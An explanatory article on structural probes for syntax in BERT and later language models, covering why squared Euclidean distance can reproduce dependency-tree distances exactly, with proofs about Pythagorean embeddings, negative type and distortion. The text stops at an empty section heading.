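# Squared distance and the geometry of parse trees in contextual word vectors

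## What does a structural probe measure, and where does the square come in?

A structural probe is a single matrix used to find grammatical structure inside a language model. Multiplying the model's vector for each word by this matrix gives new vectors, and the squared distance between any two of them is close to the number of grammatical links between the two words. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and tested it on two English language models, ELMo and BERT. Neither model had been given parse trees, as input or as training targets, but the trees recovered from their vectors matched the reference parses on roughly four links in five.

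Most of the structural probe's design is an obvious first choice, but squaring the distance is odd.

### Dependency trees and tree distance

A dependency tree is a parse of a sentence in which each word is a node and each edge is a grammatical relation between a head word and its dependent. In "Sam eats red meat", the adjective "red" depends on the noun "meat", which depends on the verb "eats". Every word depends on exactly one other word, except the root, which depends on nothing and is usually the main verb. *Stanford typed dependencies manual* (de Marneffe and Manning, 2008) lists 55 such relations for English, from subjects and objects to the parts of compound numbers. Hewitt and Manning used this scheme for their trees.

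A convenient example is "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", which Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used for one of their plots. The root is "has". Its subject is "field", which has "The" as a dependent, and its object is "reserves". From "reserves" the tree runs on through the preposition "of" to "barrels", then to "million", and finally to "21". That makes eight words and seven edges:

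The – field – has – reserves – of – barrels – million – 21

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. With the words in their spoken order, the distances are:

| | The | field | has | reserves | of | 21 | million | barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **field** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **has** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
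| **reserves** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **of** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **21** | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **million** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **barrels** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Tree distance and word order mostly agree here, except near the end. "Of" and "21" are adjacent in the sentence but three edges apart in the tree, while "of" and "barrels" have two words between them but are one edge apart.

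The table contains the whole tree except the direction of its edges, since joining every pair of words that has a 1 recovers the tree. A set of points whose distances matched the table would therefore represent the same tree geometrically. No word in this example has more than two neighbours, so the tree is an unbranched chain, which will matter later. Such trees are unusual, and adding one adjective, as in "The old field has reserves", gives "field" three neighbours.

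### Word vectors and BERT

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space of many dimensions. Older systems such as word2vec gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared. BERT and its successors compute a new vector for each occurrence, called a contextual word vector, so "field" has different vectors in a sentence about oil and a sentence about wheat.

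*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trains a model mainly by having it fill gaps in text. The procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The training text was about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no grammatical annotation. Each layer of the model takes in one vector per token and combines it with information from the rest of the sentence to produce a new vector for that token. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

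A word in a given sentence has one vector for each layer of the model, and Hewitt and Manning fitted a separate probe at each layer. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.

### The probe

Write $h_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th word in a sentence, and $B$ for the probe's matrix. Hewitt and Manning define the squared distance between two words as

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^T \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

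To compute the squared distance between two word vectors, the probe subtracts one from the other, multiplies the difference by $B$, and takes the inner product of the result with itself, which is the sum of its squared coordinates. Suppose two vectors in three dimensions differ by (1, 2, 5), and $B$ keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third. This leaves (1, 2), so the squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. The ordinary distance is the square root of 5, about 2.24, so using the squared distance adds no step to the calculation and omits the root.

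The probe uses a matrix $B$ because BERT's vectors encode much besides grammar, such as word meaning, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between them to follow the parse tree. Multiplying by $B$ can shrink or delete the directions unrelated to syntax and stretch the ones that are related. The resulting points lie in what we can call the probe space. Hewitt and Manning give this space as many dimensions as the original vectors by default, though far fewer are enough. Two different vectors can map to the same point if they differ only in directions that $B$ deletes.

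Equivalently, if we set $A = B^T B$, the formula becomes $(h_i - h_j)^T A (h_i - h_j)$, which is a squared distance in the original space under a different inner product. The hypothesis is that there is a single matrix $A$ for which, in every sentence, this squared distance equals the number of edges between the two words in the parse tree. This is a demanding condition because the same matrix has to give the right distance for every pair of words, including pairs with no direct relation.

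To find $B$, Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences that linguists had parsed, with the parses converted to dependency trees. BERT's own weights stay frozen. Only $B$ changes, by gradient descent, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the training sentences, $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$, and $d_{T_\ell}$ is the tree distance. The vertical bars make this an L1 loss: a prediction that is off by 2 costs exactly twice as much as one that is off by 1. It is easy to mix up two possible squares here. The square in the formula belongs to the distance, and the error carries none. Dividing by $|s_\ell|^2$ evens out the sentences, because the 8-word example supplies 64 ordered pairs of words and a 40-word sentence supplies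 1,600.

For BERT-large, a full-size $B$ has just over a million entries. With that many parameters, the probe could overfit its training sentences, so the scores come from sentences outside the training set.

### From distances back to a tree

The fitted probe produces a table of real numbers, while the true table contains integers. To get a tree from the probe's table, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One standard procedure goes through the pairs from nearest to farthest and joins each pair unless a path already connects them. Given the exact distances above, it would pick the seven pairs at distance 1 and stop.

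The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of true edges that this spanning tree recovers. It ignores which word is the head, the type of relation, and punctuation. If the predicted tree for the oil sentence attached "of" to "21" and made no other mistake, it would get six of the seven edges right, or 86 per cent. Joining every word to the next one gives the same tree, so a good score on this sentence would prove very little. Over the whole test set, joining adjacent words recovers slightly under half of the edges.

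Hewitt and Manning also report the distance Spearman (DSpr.), which uses all the distances, not only the short ones. For each word, they rank the other words of the sentence by true tree distance and by predicted distance, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For "of", for instance, "reserves" and "barrels" should rank nearest and "The" farthest. They average the correlations within each sentence length, then across lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that common lengths do not count more than rare ones.

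Neither score depends on which word of a pair is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning fit a second probe, with its own matrix, to predict each word's depth, which is the number of edges between the word and the root. Here the squared length of the transformed vector, $\|Bh_i\|^2$, should equal the depth. In the example, "has" should be at depth 0, "field" and "reserves" at 1, and "21" at 5. Of two words that share an edge, the deeper one is the dependent. The depth probe also uses a square, which raises the same question, but distance is the simpler case to follow.

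These were the 2019 results for the strongest layers:

| Model and layer | UUAS (%) | DSpr. | Root correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

People usually quote the score of 82.5 for layer 15 of BERT-large, which has a distance Spearman of 0.86. At 82.5, the probe misplaces a little more than one edge in six, which would be poor for a parser. Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep network reading the same vectors would almost certainly parse better. But they wanted a strict test of one geometric claim, and a more flexible probe would have made a good score harder to interpret.

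The structural probe is still used on models newer than BERT. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, fitted the same squared distance with the same L1 loss to 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?", in which the lower subject and its verb are always one edge apart. In all 13 models, at a majority of layers, the probe put these two words closer together in the first type than in a baseline type ("What did she see him eat?"), and farther apart in the second. The probe's distances evidently depend on more than the number of edges it was trained to match.

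*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks the UUAS down by grammatical relation in BERT and four other models, among them ModernBERT and GPT-J. Recovery drops steeply over the first few words of separation between head and dependent and then levels off, so a single average covers very uneven performance. In the oil sentence, the edge the probe would be likely to miss is the one from "of" to "barrels". *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) applies the squared distance to targets beyond syntax, looking for the articulation of vowels in speech models and the WordNet hierarchy of nouns in text models such as Llama 2.

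### The question about the square

All of these studies took the square from a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Manning, who chose it for practical reasons and wrote in a footnote that squared distance "consistently performs better". The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the improvement considerable. The 2019 paper has no scores for an unsquared probe, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

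In an appendix, they explained why it seemed strange that squared distance between word vectors matches tree distance better than unsquared distance does. Tree distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one word to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Squared distance can break this rule. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 for each short step but 4 from end to end, so the route through the middle point totals 2, half the direct distance.

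They also pointed out that once training is over, the choice between squared and ordinary distance makes no difference to the tree. Taking square roots of all the predicted distances leaves their order unchanged, and the spanning tree and the Spearman correlation depend only on that order. The choice does matter during training, because the loss compares the actual numbers. "The" and "21" are seven edges apart, and if the squared distance between them is 7, the ordinary distance is only about 2.65, so the two versions have different targets.

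Hewitt and Manning left it to future work to explain why squared distance works better than distance, and to find which function of distance would encode tree distance best. They suggested that the answer might have to do with the gradients of the loss, or with how easily a given function can match the exact tree distances.

Coenen and colleagues took up the second idea and gave it a precise form. Take any set of objects with distances $d(x, y)$ between them, such as the words of a sentence with their tree distances. A *power-p embedding* places each object $x$ at a point $f(x)$ in Euclidean space so that

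$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|^p = d(x, y)$$

for every pair. With $p = 1$, ordinary distance equals tree distance. With $p = 2$, squared distance does, and Coenen and colleagues call this case a *Pythagorean embedding*. The words "field", "has" and "reserves" show where the name comes from. Their tree distances are 1, 1 and 2, and three points have those squared distances when they form a right-angled triangle with "has" at the corner, since 1 + 1 = 2 is then Pythagoras's theorem. These three points also satisfy the triangle inequality under squared distance. Points in general need not, but a particular set of points can.

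In these terms, the 2019 result is evidence for an approximate Pythagorean embedding of parse trees. In a note published through Google PAIR, a research group at Google, the same researchers call the squaring "an intriguing puzzle" and offer some potential answers. The question of which powers allow an exact copy of every tree has a definite answer that can be proved. Whether that answer explains why the probe succeeds on BERT and later models, or shows only that it could have succeeded, depends on the vectors those models produce.

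## Why can plain Euclidean distance not reproduce a branching tree?

Plain Euclidean distance can reproduce a tree exactly only if the tree has no branches, and four words are enough to show why. In the parse tree of "The old field has reserves", the word "field" is one edge from each of "The", "old" and "has", and any two of those three are two edges apart. The four words form a star, with "field" as the hub and the other three as leaves.

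Suppose that ordinary distance equals tree distance for these words. "The" and "old" are then 2 apart, and each is 1 from "field". In Euclidean space, a detour through a third point adds no length only if that point lies on the straight line between the other two, so "field" must be the midpoint of "The" and "old". By the same reasoning, it is the midpoint of "The" and "has". But once "The" and "field" are fixed, only one position for the other word makes "field" the midpoint. "Old" and "has" must therefore be at the same point, which makes their distance 0 when it should be 2. Coenen and colleagues give this argument in an appendix. It holds in any number of dimensions, so longer vectors do not help.

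Every branching tree has a node with at least three neighbours, so it contains a copy of this star, and plain Euclidean distance cannot reproduce it exactly. A chain can be reproduced by placing its nodes at 0, 1, 2 and so on along a line. The eight words of the oil sentence form a chain and could sit at 0 to 7, but adding the word "old" creates a branch, which makes an exact copy impossible.

The obstruction is specific to Euclidean distance. If we instead add up the absolute differences between coordinates, the distance a taxi drives on a street grid, a path can bend without being longer than the distance between its endpoints. Every tree then embeds with its distances exactly preserved, as the survey *Finite metric spaces* notes.

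### Exponents between 1 and 2

A power-p embedding with p below 1 fails even for a chain of three nodes, because the two ends would have to be more than 2 apart while each is 1 from the middle node. For p between 1 and 2, whether an embedding exists depends on the tree.

In a star, a power-p embedding puts every leaf at distance 1 from the hub and every pair of leaves at distance $2^{1/p}$. The angle between any two edges at the hub is therefore 180 degrees for p = 1, about 105 for p = 1.5, and exactly 90 for p = 2. The number of leaves that fit depends on how many directions can all be that far apart from one another. The largest angle that can separate every pair is 120 degrees for three directions, 109.5 for four (the corners of a tetrahedron seen from its centre), and 104.5 for five, which requires four dimensions. For p = 1.5, the star can therefore have at most four leaves.

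The general rule comes from a bound that Coenen and colleagues cite as a folk theorem: among any k unit vectors, some pair has an inner product of at least −1/(k−1). The proof takes one line. The squared length of the sum of the vectors cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = k + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j .$$

The last sum has k(k−1) terms, so their average is at least −1/(k−1), and at least one term is no smaller than the average. Now put the hub at the origin, so that the leaves are unit vectors. The squared distance between two leaves is $2 - 2\,v_i \cdot v_j$, and for some pair this is at most 2k/(k−1). The embedding needs it to be $2^{2/p}$ for every pair. Solving for k gives

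$$k \le 1 + \frac{1}{2^{2/p - 1} - 1}.$$

Stars within this limit do fit. We can put the leaves at the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) and the hub at its centre, then lift the hub into a new dimension until the angles between its branches shrink to the right size.

The largest star that can be reproduced has 2 leaves for p = 1, 4 for p = 1.5, 27 for p = 1.9 and 287 for p = 1.99. The limit is finite for every p below 2, so no such p works for all trees. Ordinary sentences can exceed the smaller limits. In "Yesterday Sam quietly gave Kim money", all five other words depend on "gave", and this star requires an exponent of at least 1.51.

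### Each finite tree still has room below 2

Every finite tree fits at some exponent below 2, though the exponent varies from tree to tree. The star with three leaves, for example, fits exactly at p = 1.27. This theorem therefore cannot be strengthened to say that no branching tree fits at any exponent below 2.

The proof uses a condition called negative type. Give each node $x_i$ a weight $\eta_i$, positive or negative, so that all the weights add up to zero. A tree has *q-negative type* if, for every such choice of weights,

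$$\sum_{i,j} \eta_i \eta_j \, d(x_i, x_j)^q \le 0,$$

and *strict* q-negative type if the sum is below zero except when all the weights are zero.

The q-negative type condition holds whenever there are points $y_i$ in Euclidean space whose squared distances are $d(x_i, x_j)^q$, because expanding the squares turns the sum into $-2\|\sum_i \eta_i y_i\|^2$, which cannot be positive. The converse, that such points exist whenever a finite set of distances meets the condition, goes back to Isaac Schoenberg in the 1930s. Capdeville (2024) proves both directions in about a page in *Isometric embedding of the n-point spaces into the space of spaces*. Since a power-p embedding has squared distances $d^{2/p}$, it exists exactly when the tree has q-negative type for q = 2/p. Plain distance (p = 1) therefore corresponds to q = 2, and squared distance (p = 2) to q = 1.

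For a three-leaf star with weight −3 on the hub and 1 on each leaf, the sum is $6 \cdot 2^q - 18$. At q = 2 the sum is +6, which again rules out plain distance. At q = 1 it is −6. It reaches zero at q = 1.58, or p = 1.26, which is the smallest exponent possible for this star.

For q = 1 we can work out the sum for any tree one edge at a time. Cutting an edge e splits the tree into two parts. If the weights in one part add up to $S_e$, those in the other add up to $-S_e$. The edge adds 1 to the distance between two nodes exactly when it separates them, so it contributes $-2S_e^2$, and

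$$\sum_{i,j} \eta_i \eta_j \, d(x_i, x_j) = -2 \sum_e S_e^2 .$$

This is negative unless every $S_e$ is zero, in which case all the weights are zero too, as one can check by working inwards from the leaves. Finite trees therefore have strict 1-negative type. In *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*, Doust and Weston (2007) credit this result to Hjorth and colleagues and build on a version of the same formula. By Schoenberg's theorem, the result also guarantees that every tree has a Pythagorean embedding, although an explicit construction is simpler.

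The exponent can be slightly below 2 because the negative type is strict. Faver, Kochalski and colleagues (2012), in *Roundness properties of ultrametric spaces*, show that strict negative type corresponds to an embedding in which no point lies in the flat space through the others, as with the corners of a tetrahedron. If we change a tetrahedron's edge lengths very slightly, the new lengths still form a tetrahedron. In the same way, a finite tree still has an embedding when q rises slightly above 1.

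How far q can rise depends on the tree. Li and Weston (2009), in *Strict p-negative type of a metric space*, derived a guaranteed value from the number of nodes n and the diameter Δ, which is the number of edges on the longest path. When n is even, every q up to

$$1 + \frac{1}{\ln \Delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\Delta\,(n-1)\,(1 - 2/n)}\right)$$

is safe. For a sentence of 20 words with a diameter of 8, this works out to an exact embedding for every exponent from about 1.993 upwards. The true figure is probably a good deal lower. Levy-Moore, Nichols and Weston (2016), in *Comparing the generalized roundness of metric spaces*, state without proof that the star is the most demanding tree of any given size, and a 20-node star needs only 1.86.

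The limit on how many dependents a word can have does not permanently lower the exponent, because depth has the same effect as a crowded hub. Caffarelli, Doust and Weston (2010) showed in *Metric trees of generalized roundness one* that the infinite tree in which every node has two children allows no exponent below 2, although none of its nodes has more than three neighbours. The same is true of an infinite comb, a chain with one extra leaf attached to each node. The phrase "the lid of the box on the shelf in the hall" has a similar shape, with a "the" attached to every noun.

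If sentence length is limited, an exponent below 2 is enough. There are only finitely many trees with 50 nodes or fewer, so a single exponent below 2 would work for every sentence of up to 50 words. If the star is the worst case, 1.95 is enough. The smallest exponent that works for every tree is 2, but no collection of actual sentences requires an exponent of exactly 2.

### Exponents above 2

Nothing goes wrong above 2 either. Schoenberg proved that a set of points with a power-p embedding also has one for every larger exponent. Moving to a larger exponent means raising every distance to some power c between 0 and 1, and Capdeville's proof rests on writing that power as an integral of Gaussian functions:

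$$t^{2c} = \frac{1}{I}\int_0^\infty \big(1 - e^{-t^2x^2}\big)\, x^{-1-2c}\, dx ,$$

where I is a positive constant. Substitute the distances for t, multiply by the weights and add up. The 1 drops out because the weights sum to zero, and what remains is minus an integral of $\sum \eta_i\eta_j e^{-x^2 d^2}$. For points in Euclidean space that sum is never negative, so the total is never positive, which is the negative-type condition for the new distances.

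Every tree therefore also has an exact embedding for p = 3 or p = 10, but the distances become harder to tell apart as p grows. At p = 10, the ordinary distances in the oil sentence would all lie between 1 and about 1.21. Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple way to describe the embeddings for these larger values of p, whereas the one for p = 2 is easy to describe. So requiring an exact embedding counts against plain distance but gives no reason to prefer the square to the cube.

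### How much plain distance loses

Vectors from a real language model are unlikely to reproduce a tree exactly, so we should also measure how badly plain distance fails. The usual measure is *distortion*. To compute it, we rescale the embedding by the smallest factor that leaves no distance shorter than it is in the tree. The distortion is then the largest factor by which any distance is too long, and a distortion of 1 means a perfect copy up to scale.

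For a star with $k$ leaves, the best arrangement puts the leaves at the corners of a regular simplex with sides of length 2 and the hub at its centre. The distances between leaves are then right, but each leaf is $\sqrt{2(k-1)/k}$ from the hub when it should be 1. The inequality for sums of vectors shows that no arrangement does better. If every leaf is within $D$ of the hub, the average squared distance between leaves is at most $2D^2k/(k-1)$. This average has to be at least 4 because the leaves should be 2 apart, so $D$ is at least $\sqrt{2(k-1)/k}$.

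| Leaves | Smallest exponent for an exact copy | Best distortion under plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| 27 | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| no limit | 2 | 1.41 |

So even a hub with a thousand leaves can be embedded in Euclidean space with no more than 41 per cent distortion. Distortion can grow without limit only when a tree branches repeatedly. In 1986 Jean Bourgain showed that a complete binary tree of depth h has a distortion of order $\sqrt{\log h}$. *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2002) gives a short proof of the lower bound. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) shows that an infinite tree can be embedded with finite distortion unless it contains arbitrarily large, roughly undistorted copies of complete binary trees.

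*On embedding trees into uniformly convex Banach spaces* (Matoušek, 1999) gives the matching upper bound. Every tree with n nodes can be embedded in Euclidean space with distortion at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log\log n}$. A complete binary tree has depth about log n, so the two bounds agree up to a constant. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (Popescu, 2026) still uses them as the standard result.

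Neither bound gives a numerical distortion for a 20-word sentence, because both leave the constant unspecified. They do show that distortion grows very slowly with tree size, since $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$ increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 40 nodes and a million. For small trees, we can look for a good arrangement directly. For example, the complete binary tree with seven nodes can have its root at the origin, the root's children at (±1.203, 0, 0), one pair of leaves at (1.871, ±1, 0) and the other at (−1.871, 0, ±1). No distance is then shorter than the tree distance, and none is more than about 20 per cent longer, compared with 29 per cent for a seven-node star.

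A probe can still recover every edge despite errors of this size. If the distortion is below 2, we can scale the embedding so that every true edge is shorter than 2 and every other pair of words is at least 2 apart. The minimum spanning tree then consists of exactly the true edges. All stars and the seven-node binary tree meet this condition, so plain distance could in principle reach a UUAS of 100 per cent on them. The fact that plain distance cannot copy a tree exactly therefore does not by itself explain why Hewitt and Manning got better results with squared distance.

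## Why does every tree fit exactly once distances are squared?

Squared distances can match the path lengths in any tree exactly because squared lengths add when edges meet at right angles. Every path must therefore turn at a right angle at each node, which is possible in a space with enough dimensions to give every edge its own perpendicular direction. Ordinary lengths add only along a straight line, so matching a tree with plain distance would require every path to be straight, which is impossible where the tree branches.

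### The construction

A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges. Give each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and put the root at the origin. Every other node goes one step away from its parent, along the vector of the edge between them. Coenen and colleagues write this as

$$f(t_0) = 0, \qquad f(t_i) = e_i + f(\text{parent}(t_i)),$$

where $t_0$ is the root and $e_i$ is the vector for the edge above node $t_i$. The position of a word is then the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root.

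To see that this works, take two words x and y and subtract one position from the other. Their paths from the root may run together for a while before they part. The edges on the common stretch appear in both sums and cancel. What remains is the edges from the parting point down to x, with a plus sign, and those down to y, with a minus sign. Together they make up the path between x and y. If that path has m edges, the difference is a sum of m perpendicular unit vectors, some of them reversed, and Pythagoras's theorem gives it a squared length of m:

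$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2 = m = d(x, y).$$

That completes the proof. At no point does it matter how many neighbours a node has.

In the oil sentence the root is "has", and there are seven edges. If we name each coordinate after the lower word of its edge, the positions are:

| | field | The | reserves | of | barrels | million | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **has** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
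| **field** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **The** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **reserves** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **of** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **barrels** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **million** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **21** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared distances for these three pairs match the table of tree distances. "Field" minus "reserves" is (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has squared length 2. "Of" minus "21" is (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1), which has squared length 3 because the two edges from "has" to "of" cancel. "The" minus "21" is (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1), which has squared length 7.

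Squared distances also fit when the tree branches. Adding "old" to the sentence adds an eighth coordinate, which is 0 for every existing word, and puts "old" at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Its squared distance is 1 from "field" and 2 from both "The" and "has", which matches the tree. Under plain distance, "old" and "has" had to be at the same point. With squared distance, "The", "old" and "has" are the three corners next to "field" on a cube. Any further dependent of "field" would take another coordinate.

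Every coordinate is 0 or 1, so the words sit at corners of a many-dimensional cube. Two coordinates can differ only by 0, 1 or −1, and squaring any of these gives its absolute value. The squared Euclidean distance between two words therefore equals their taxicab distance, so taxicab distance also reproduces every tree. This equality depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the points can change their taxicab distances but not their Euclidean ones. A structural probe's axes, however, have no meaning of their own, because any rotation of its output leaves its distances and loss unchanged.

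The edges can have different lengths. An edge of weight w becomes a step of length $\sqrt{w}$, perpendicular to the other steps, so the squared distance between two nodes equals their distance in the tree, which is the total weight on the path between them. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic Trees and Euclidean Embeddings*, use this general version for evolutionary trees, where an edge's length represents the amount of change between ancestor and descendant. If the edge from "field" to "The" had weight 0.5 and the edge from "has" to "field" had weight 2, the steps would be about 0.71 and 1.41 long, and the squared distance from "has" to "The" would be 2.5. A language model could therefore give some grammatical relations longer edges than others and still keep every edge perpendicular to the rest.

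### Inner products count shared edges

With the coordinates above, the inner product of two words' vectors is the number of edges that their paths from the root have in common. Multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding the results counts the coordinates where both rows have a 1. The rows for "of" and "21" have two such coordinates, so their inner product is 2. The inner product is also the depth of the words' lowest common ancestor, the last word that both paths pass through. For "The" and "21" that word is "has", at depth 0, so their vectors are perpendicular.

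The table of inner products between all pairs of points is the *Gram matrix*. We can fill it in from the tree distances alone:

$$f(x) \cdot f(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{depth}(x) + \text{depth}(y) - d(x, y)\big).$$

Adding the two depths counts the shared edges twice and the other edges once. Subtracting the distance between the words removes the edges counted once. For "of" and "21" the formula gives half of 2 + 5 − 3, which is 2 again. Capdeville gives the general rule, in which any point can serve as the root. A set of distances fits into Euclidean space exactly when the Gram matrix computed from it has no negative eigenvalues, and the rank of the matrix is the number of dimensions the points need.

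The inner product of a word's vector with itself equals the word's depth. "The" has two 1s in its row and is at depth 2, while "21" has five and is at depth 5. Hewitt and Manning trained their depth probe to find this relationship, so one arrangement of points could serve both their probes.

The distance probe subtracts one vector from another, so the location of the origin doesn't matter, but the depth probe needs the origin to be at the root. For one matrix to do both jobs, it would have to send the root word of every sentence, usually the main verb, to the zero vector or very near it. Matching all the distances does not guarantee this. Matching all the depths guarantees even less about distances, since "field" and "reserves" could both be one unit from the origin and also be at the same point.

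Distances alone cannot identify the root. Layer and Rhodes show that building the embedding outward from a different node gives the original embedding after some reflections and a shift. Starting from "The" instead of "has" would only swap 0 and 1 in the "field" and "The" columns of the table, so every distance would stay the same.

Layer and Rhodes also work out the inner product between the vectors for two paths through the tree. The path from "The" to "of" and the path from "field" to "21" share three edges and cross them in the same direction, so the inner product of their vectors is 3. Reversing one of the paths changes it to −3. If two paths share no edges, the inner product is 0, so their vectors are perpendicular.

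### What an exact match forces

Any two arrangements whose squared distances match a tree exactly differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, because the distances determine the Gram matrix, and the Gram matrix determines every length and angle. For this reason Coenen and colleagues call the construction the canonical Pythagorean embedding, or canonical embedding for short. Its right angles follow from the distances, so if a structural probe matched every distance in a sentence exactly, the edges in the probe space would have to be perpendicular unit vectors, whatever process had produced the model's vectors.

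A formula for the inner product of two edges makes this concrete. Let one edge run from a to b and the other from c to d, writing the same letters for the words' positions. Expanding the squares gives

$$(b - a)\cdot(d - c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|a-d\|^2 + \|b-c\|^2 - \|a-c\|^2 - \|b-d\|^2\big).$$

For the edge from "The" to "field" and the edge from "million" to "21", the right-hand side is half of 7 + 5 − 6 − 6, which is 0. If every squared distance in a sentence were within 0.1 of the tree distance, then by the same formula the inner product of two edges could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, and the angle between them anywhere from about 77 to 103 degrees. A real probe's errors are often larger, so the angles between its edges have to be measured.

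The sums in that example, 7 + 5 and 6 + 6, come from a standard test for trees called the *four-point condition*. Four nodes can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a total, the sum of the distances within its two pairs. In a tree, the two largest totals are always equal. Here they are both 12, and the third total, from pairing "The" with "field" and "million" with "21", is 2. Layer and Rhodes translate the condition into geometry, where the equality becomes a right angle and the requirement that the third total be no larger than the other two rules out certain obtuse angles.

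A stronger result holds for groups of words. Take two groups with no word in common, and for each group find the smallest subtree that connects it. The flat spaces through the two groups are perpendicular exactly when the two subtrees share no edge. In the table, "The", "field" and "has" differ only in the first two coordinates, so they lie in a plane. "Of", "barrels", "million" and "21" differ only in the last three, so they lie in a three-dimensional space perpendicular to that plane. Similarly, the subject phrase and the object phrase of a sentence occupy separate sets of dimensions.

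In the canonical embedding, no three words form an obtuse angle. By the law of cosines, the angle at b in a triangle abc is obtuse only if the squared distance from a to c is greater than the sum of the other two squared distances. This never happens because the squared distances are tree distances, which obey the triangle inequality. If b lies on the path between a and c, the angle at b is exactly 90 degrees. For example, the squared distance is 2 from "The" to "has", 5 from "has" to "21" and 7 from "The" to "21", so the three words form a right angle at "has". If b lies off the path, the angle is acute. For example, "The", "old" and "has" are all at squared distance 2 from one another, so they form an equilateral triangle.

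Squared distance violates the triangle inequality only when three points form an obtuse angle, and no three points in an exact copy of a tree do. This settles Hewitt and Manning's worry about the inequality.

Keeping all these edges at right angles requires many dimensions. If we add the words one at a time, each after its parent, every new word has a 1 in a coordinate where all the earlier words have a 0, so it lies outside the flat space that contains them. So n nodes span exactly n − 1 dimensions, and Layer and Rhodes prove the same for any selection of n nodes from a larger tree. No three words lie on a line, and no four lie in a plane. Even the unbranched oil sentence, which fits on a line under plain distance, needs seven dimensions under squared distance, because each edge is at right angles to all the others. With fewer dimensions, or with edge vectors chosen at random, the fit is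 only approximate.

The theorem also requires exactly one path between any two nodes. Suppose a grammar linked each of the three names in "Sam, Kim and Lee sang and danced" directly to both verbs. The names would then be two edges apart from one another, and so would the verbs. In a Pythagorean embedding, the names would form an equilateral triangle whose sides have squared length 2. Each verb would be at distance 1 from all three corners, so the squared distance between the verbs could be at most 4/3, but it would have to be 2. Capdeville gives this five-point network as an example with no Pythagorean embedding, and proves that no smaller example exists, because any four objects fit if their distances obey the triangle inequality.

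Some networks with loops also fit. Four nodes joined in a ring have a Pythagorean embedding as the corners of a unit square, where opposite corners are at squared distance 2. So a set of distances can match squared Euclidean distances without coming from a tree. The four-point condition is a better test, and the ring fails it because its three totals are 2, 2 and 4.

### Resistance and the graph Laplacian

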